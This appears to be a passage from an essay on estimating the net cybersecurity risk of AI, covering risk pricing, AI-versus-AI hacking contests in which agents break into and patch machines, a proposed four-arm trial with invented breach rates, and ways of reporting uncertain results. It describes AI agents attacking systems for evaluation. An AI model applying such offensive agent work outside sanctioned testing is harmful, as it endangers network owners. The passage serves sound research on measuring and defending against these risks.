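*Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) proposes a way around this "apples-to-oranges" comparison. A funder would add a price for the risk to the project's cost, then judge the scientific benefits as usual. If a project costs $2 million a year and adds a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a pandemic that costs $1 trillion, the funder would treat it as costing $3 million a year. The price could come from a central assessment, or from insurers if laboratories had to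 insure against the harm they might cause.

This method still needs an estimate of absolute risk, the number Casagrande was least confident in. It also seems less suited to AI in cybersecurity, where the main benefit is avoiding the same kind of loss that the risk creates. Putting a price on only one side would discard a comparison that is at least possible in principle. In that respect AI is an easier case than virus research, although Gryphon had the advantage of studying viruses that changed little during its work.

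### Contests between AI attackers and defenders

Another way to avoid converting unlike results is to have attackers and defenders compete over the same systems. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 such matches on a Hack The Box platform. In each 15-minute match, two teams received identical machines with hidden flaws. Each team had one AI agent to protect its own machine and another to break into the opponent's, all using Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agent had full control of its machine, while the attacking agent received only the other machine's network address.

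The p-values below compare each defensive result with the attackers' rate of entry.

| Result | Teams out of 46 | Share | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking agent got in | 13 | 28.3% | |
| Defending agent patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% | 0.02 |
| Same, with services fully available | 11 | 23.9% | 0.81 |
| Same, with services fully available and no intrusion | 7 | 15.2% | 0.21 |

The 54.3% is the share of teams that patched at least one vulnerability, not the share of vulnerabilities that defenders patched. Nobody could calculate the second figure, because Hack The Box doesn't list the flaws in each machine.

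The defenders' lead disappears once they have to keep services running, partly because agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw. For the strictest definition of defence, the 95% interval for the difference runs from a 4-point lead for defenders to a 30-point lead for attackers, so the sides could still differ.

A defence can also fall short of that definition even when the attack fails. Attackers entered 13 of the 46 machines, but only seven of the other 33 count as complete defence. On the rest, the defending agent patched nothing or the machine's services were not always available. If success means only that nobody broke in, defenders succeeded 72% of the time, although often only because the attacker found nothing in 15 minutes.

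The match results also show that a patch may reveal little about security. Attackers got into 8 of the 25 machines where the defender had patched something (32%), and 5 of the 21 where it had patched nothing (24%). Some machines probably had obvious flaws that agents on both sides found, and some attackers got in before the patch or used another flaw. That seems more likely than patching having helped the attackers. With so few matches, the difference could also be chance.

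Heldt and colleagues also found that a patch may not amount to a successful defence. In 92 of 524 tests (18%), another exploit succeeded after defensive work had stopped the original one. They also ran repeated rounds in which attackers could read the defenders' changes and respond. Attackers won 115 of the 117 rounds in which defenders had changed the code, although a repair that broke the software also counted as a win for the attacker. A fair contest therefore has to continue after the first patch and count lost services against the defender.

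Balassone and colleagues used a single model, and people sometimes had to redirect the agents. Alias Robotics, which developed the agent software, also led the study. But the more basic limitation for estimating net risk is that both sides had AI in every match, so the results cannot show how much AI changed the outcome.

### A trial with four arms

A trial that randomly gave AI to neither side, to attackers only, to defenders only or to both would provide the missing comparison. In the retest of their attack challenges, Sperisen and colleagues at RAND call for tests with active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They warn that such tests are much more complex and expensive to build, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. The trial could account for differences in skill by randomly assigning teams within each skill level.

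Suppose the outcome is whether attackers breach a realistic company network within a week, and the trial finds these invented breach rates:

| | Defenders without AI | Defenders with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers without AI | 20% | 12% |
| Attackers with AI | 40% | 25% |

AI for attackers raises the breach rate by 20 percentage points, and AI for defenders then lowers it by 15. The net effect is a rise from 20% to 25%, and no one has to decide how many saved minutes equal one completed attack. The trial also measures how the two sides' AI interacts. Defensive AI lowers the breach rate by eight points when attackers have no AI and by 15 when they do, a difference that separate trials would not measure.

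The net effect is harder to detect than either side's effect because the two partly cancel. For an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 20% to 40%, researchers would need about 80 matches in each of the two arms. For the rise from 20% to 25%, they would need about 1,100 in each. Running that many matches with human teams would be very expensive. Balassone and colleagues' 23 matches between AI agents cost $194, so 2,200 similar matches would cost less than $20,000, but the arm without AI would still need human teams.

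Counting the hours that an attacker controls any part of the network could reduce the number of matches needed, because it distinguishes a brief intrusion from a long one. The count is zero if nobody gets in and one if the defenders expel an attacker after an hour. Time to containment would be a worse measure, because it is undefined when nobody breaks in, and comparing only the breached networks would undo the randomisation. The researchers should record service outages separately, because otherwise a team could win by shutting down the whole network.

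Even a perfect four-arm trial doesn't measure how many people attack, how many attempts they make or how much a breach costs. If AI raises the breach rate from 20% to 25% but also doubles the number of attempts from 100 to 200, breaches rise from 20 to 50, rather than to the 25 expected from the higher rate alone. The trial also misses attackers who start because of AI and those who move to other targets because defences improve.

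Adoption rates must also come from outside the trial, but the four arms make them easy to include. Suppose half of all attacks involve AI, 40% of all attacks hit defenders who use AI, and the two are independent. The average breach rate is then 25.4% (0.3 × 20% + 0.3 × 40% + 0.2 × 12% + 0.2 × 25%). The analyst can recalculate this for any other adoption rates without running a new trial.

### What to report when no conversion holds

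Until such trials exist, many conversions will fail at least one of the checks, but an analyst can still report something useful. The examples below use results from earlier trials and from the invented calculations.

| Way of reporting | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Results side by side | Verdicts from AI cut the time for a queue of emails by 11%, give or take about 30 points; AI raised novices' completion of an attack chain by 18 points, give or take about 20 | Readers may subtract the numbers anyway |
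| Break-even statement | AI reduces losses if analysts stop more than one attack for every 56 hours saved | Becomes hard to read with several unknowns |
| Range by scenario | Net risk is −$80 million with 20% fewer attackers, +$150 million with no change and +$725 million with 50% more | Readers may take the middle scenario as a forecast |
| Direct expert judgement | The range of experts' estimates of total losses with and without AI | Nobody can check how the experts reached their answers |

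Every report should include the results side by side, so that other people can try a different conversion. But they give a decision-maker the least help, because they don't show whether 11% less time is worth anything.

A break-even statement works best when one unknown matters far more than the others. For example, an official can compare Gryphon's figure of one covert infection every 50 to 200 years with how often thefts from laboratories happen. With two unknowns, the analyst can draw a line on a graph between the beneficial and harmful combinations. With five, scenarios are easier to follow, as long as the analyst says how likely each one is or says that nobody knows.

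Direct expert judgement can cover effects that separate factors miss, but the result depends on which experts answer, as the dispute over Gryphon's interviews shows. It is better to ask specialists in attack and defence separately, publish the full spread of their answers and record their reasons than to report one median.

Sometimes a decision doesn't need a net figure. NSABB's working group proposed funding a risky study only if no safer method could answer the same question equally well. An AI developer could likewise ask whether giving a model to vetted defenders first would preserve most of the benefit while enabling less harm. If so, that option is better at any exchange rate between saved hours and successful attacks.

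### An uncertain number or none

Farquhar and colleagues argue that even a highly uncertain explicit estimate is better than an implicit one. People are bad at judging small probabilities, and written numbers let critics identify exactly where they disagree. Insurers already price terrorism and cyberattacks despite poor data. A laboratory that releases a model because it thinks the benefits outweigh the harm has assumed that net risk is negative, even if it refuses to estimate it.

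The main argument against publishing a number is that people repeat it without its conditions. Balassone and colleagues stress that the defenders' advantage disappears when services have to stay available. A year later, one of them, Mayoral-Vilches, summarised the result without that condition, writing that AI defenders "out-patch attackers". People would probably drop the assumptions behind a dollar figure for net risk even faster. The figure could also make a guess look like a measurement and discourage people from collecting the data that would replace the guess.

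Both arguments seem right, and they support publishing a number only in a form that shows how uncertain it is. The small sampling exercise in the worked example gave an average net risk of $219 million, with a 64% chance that AI increases losses and a 30% chance that it reduces them. Reporting only "$219 million" would be misleading, and the last two digits are meaningless. It is more honest, and still useful, to write that AI is probably harmful, perhaps by a few hundred million dollars, but has about a three-in-ten chance of being beneficial. If an essential link has no data and could plausibly vary a hundredfold, even that wording is too confident, and the analyst should publish the link's break-even value instead.
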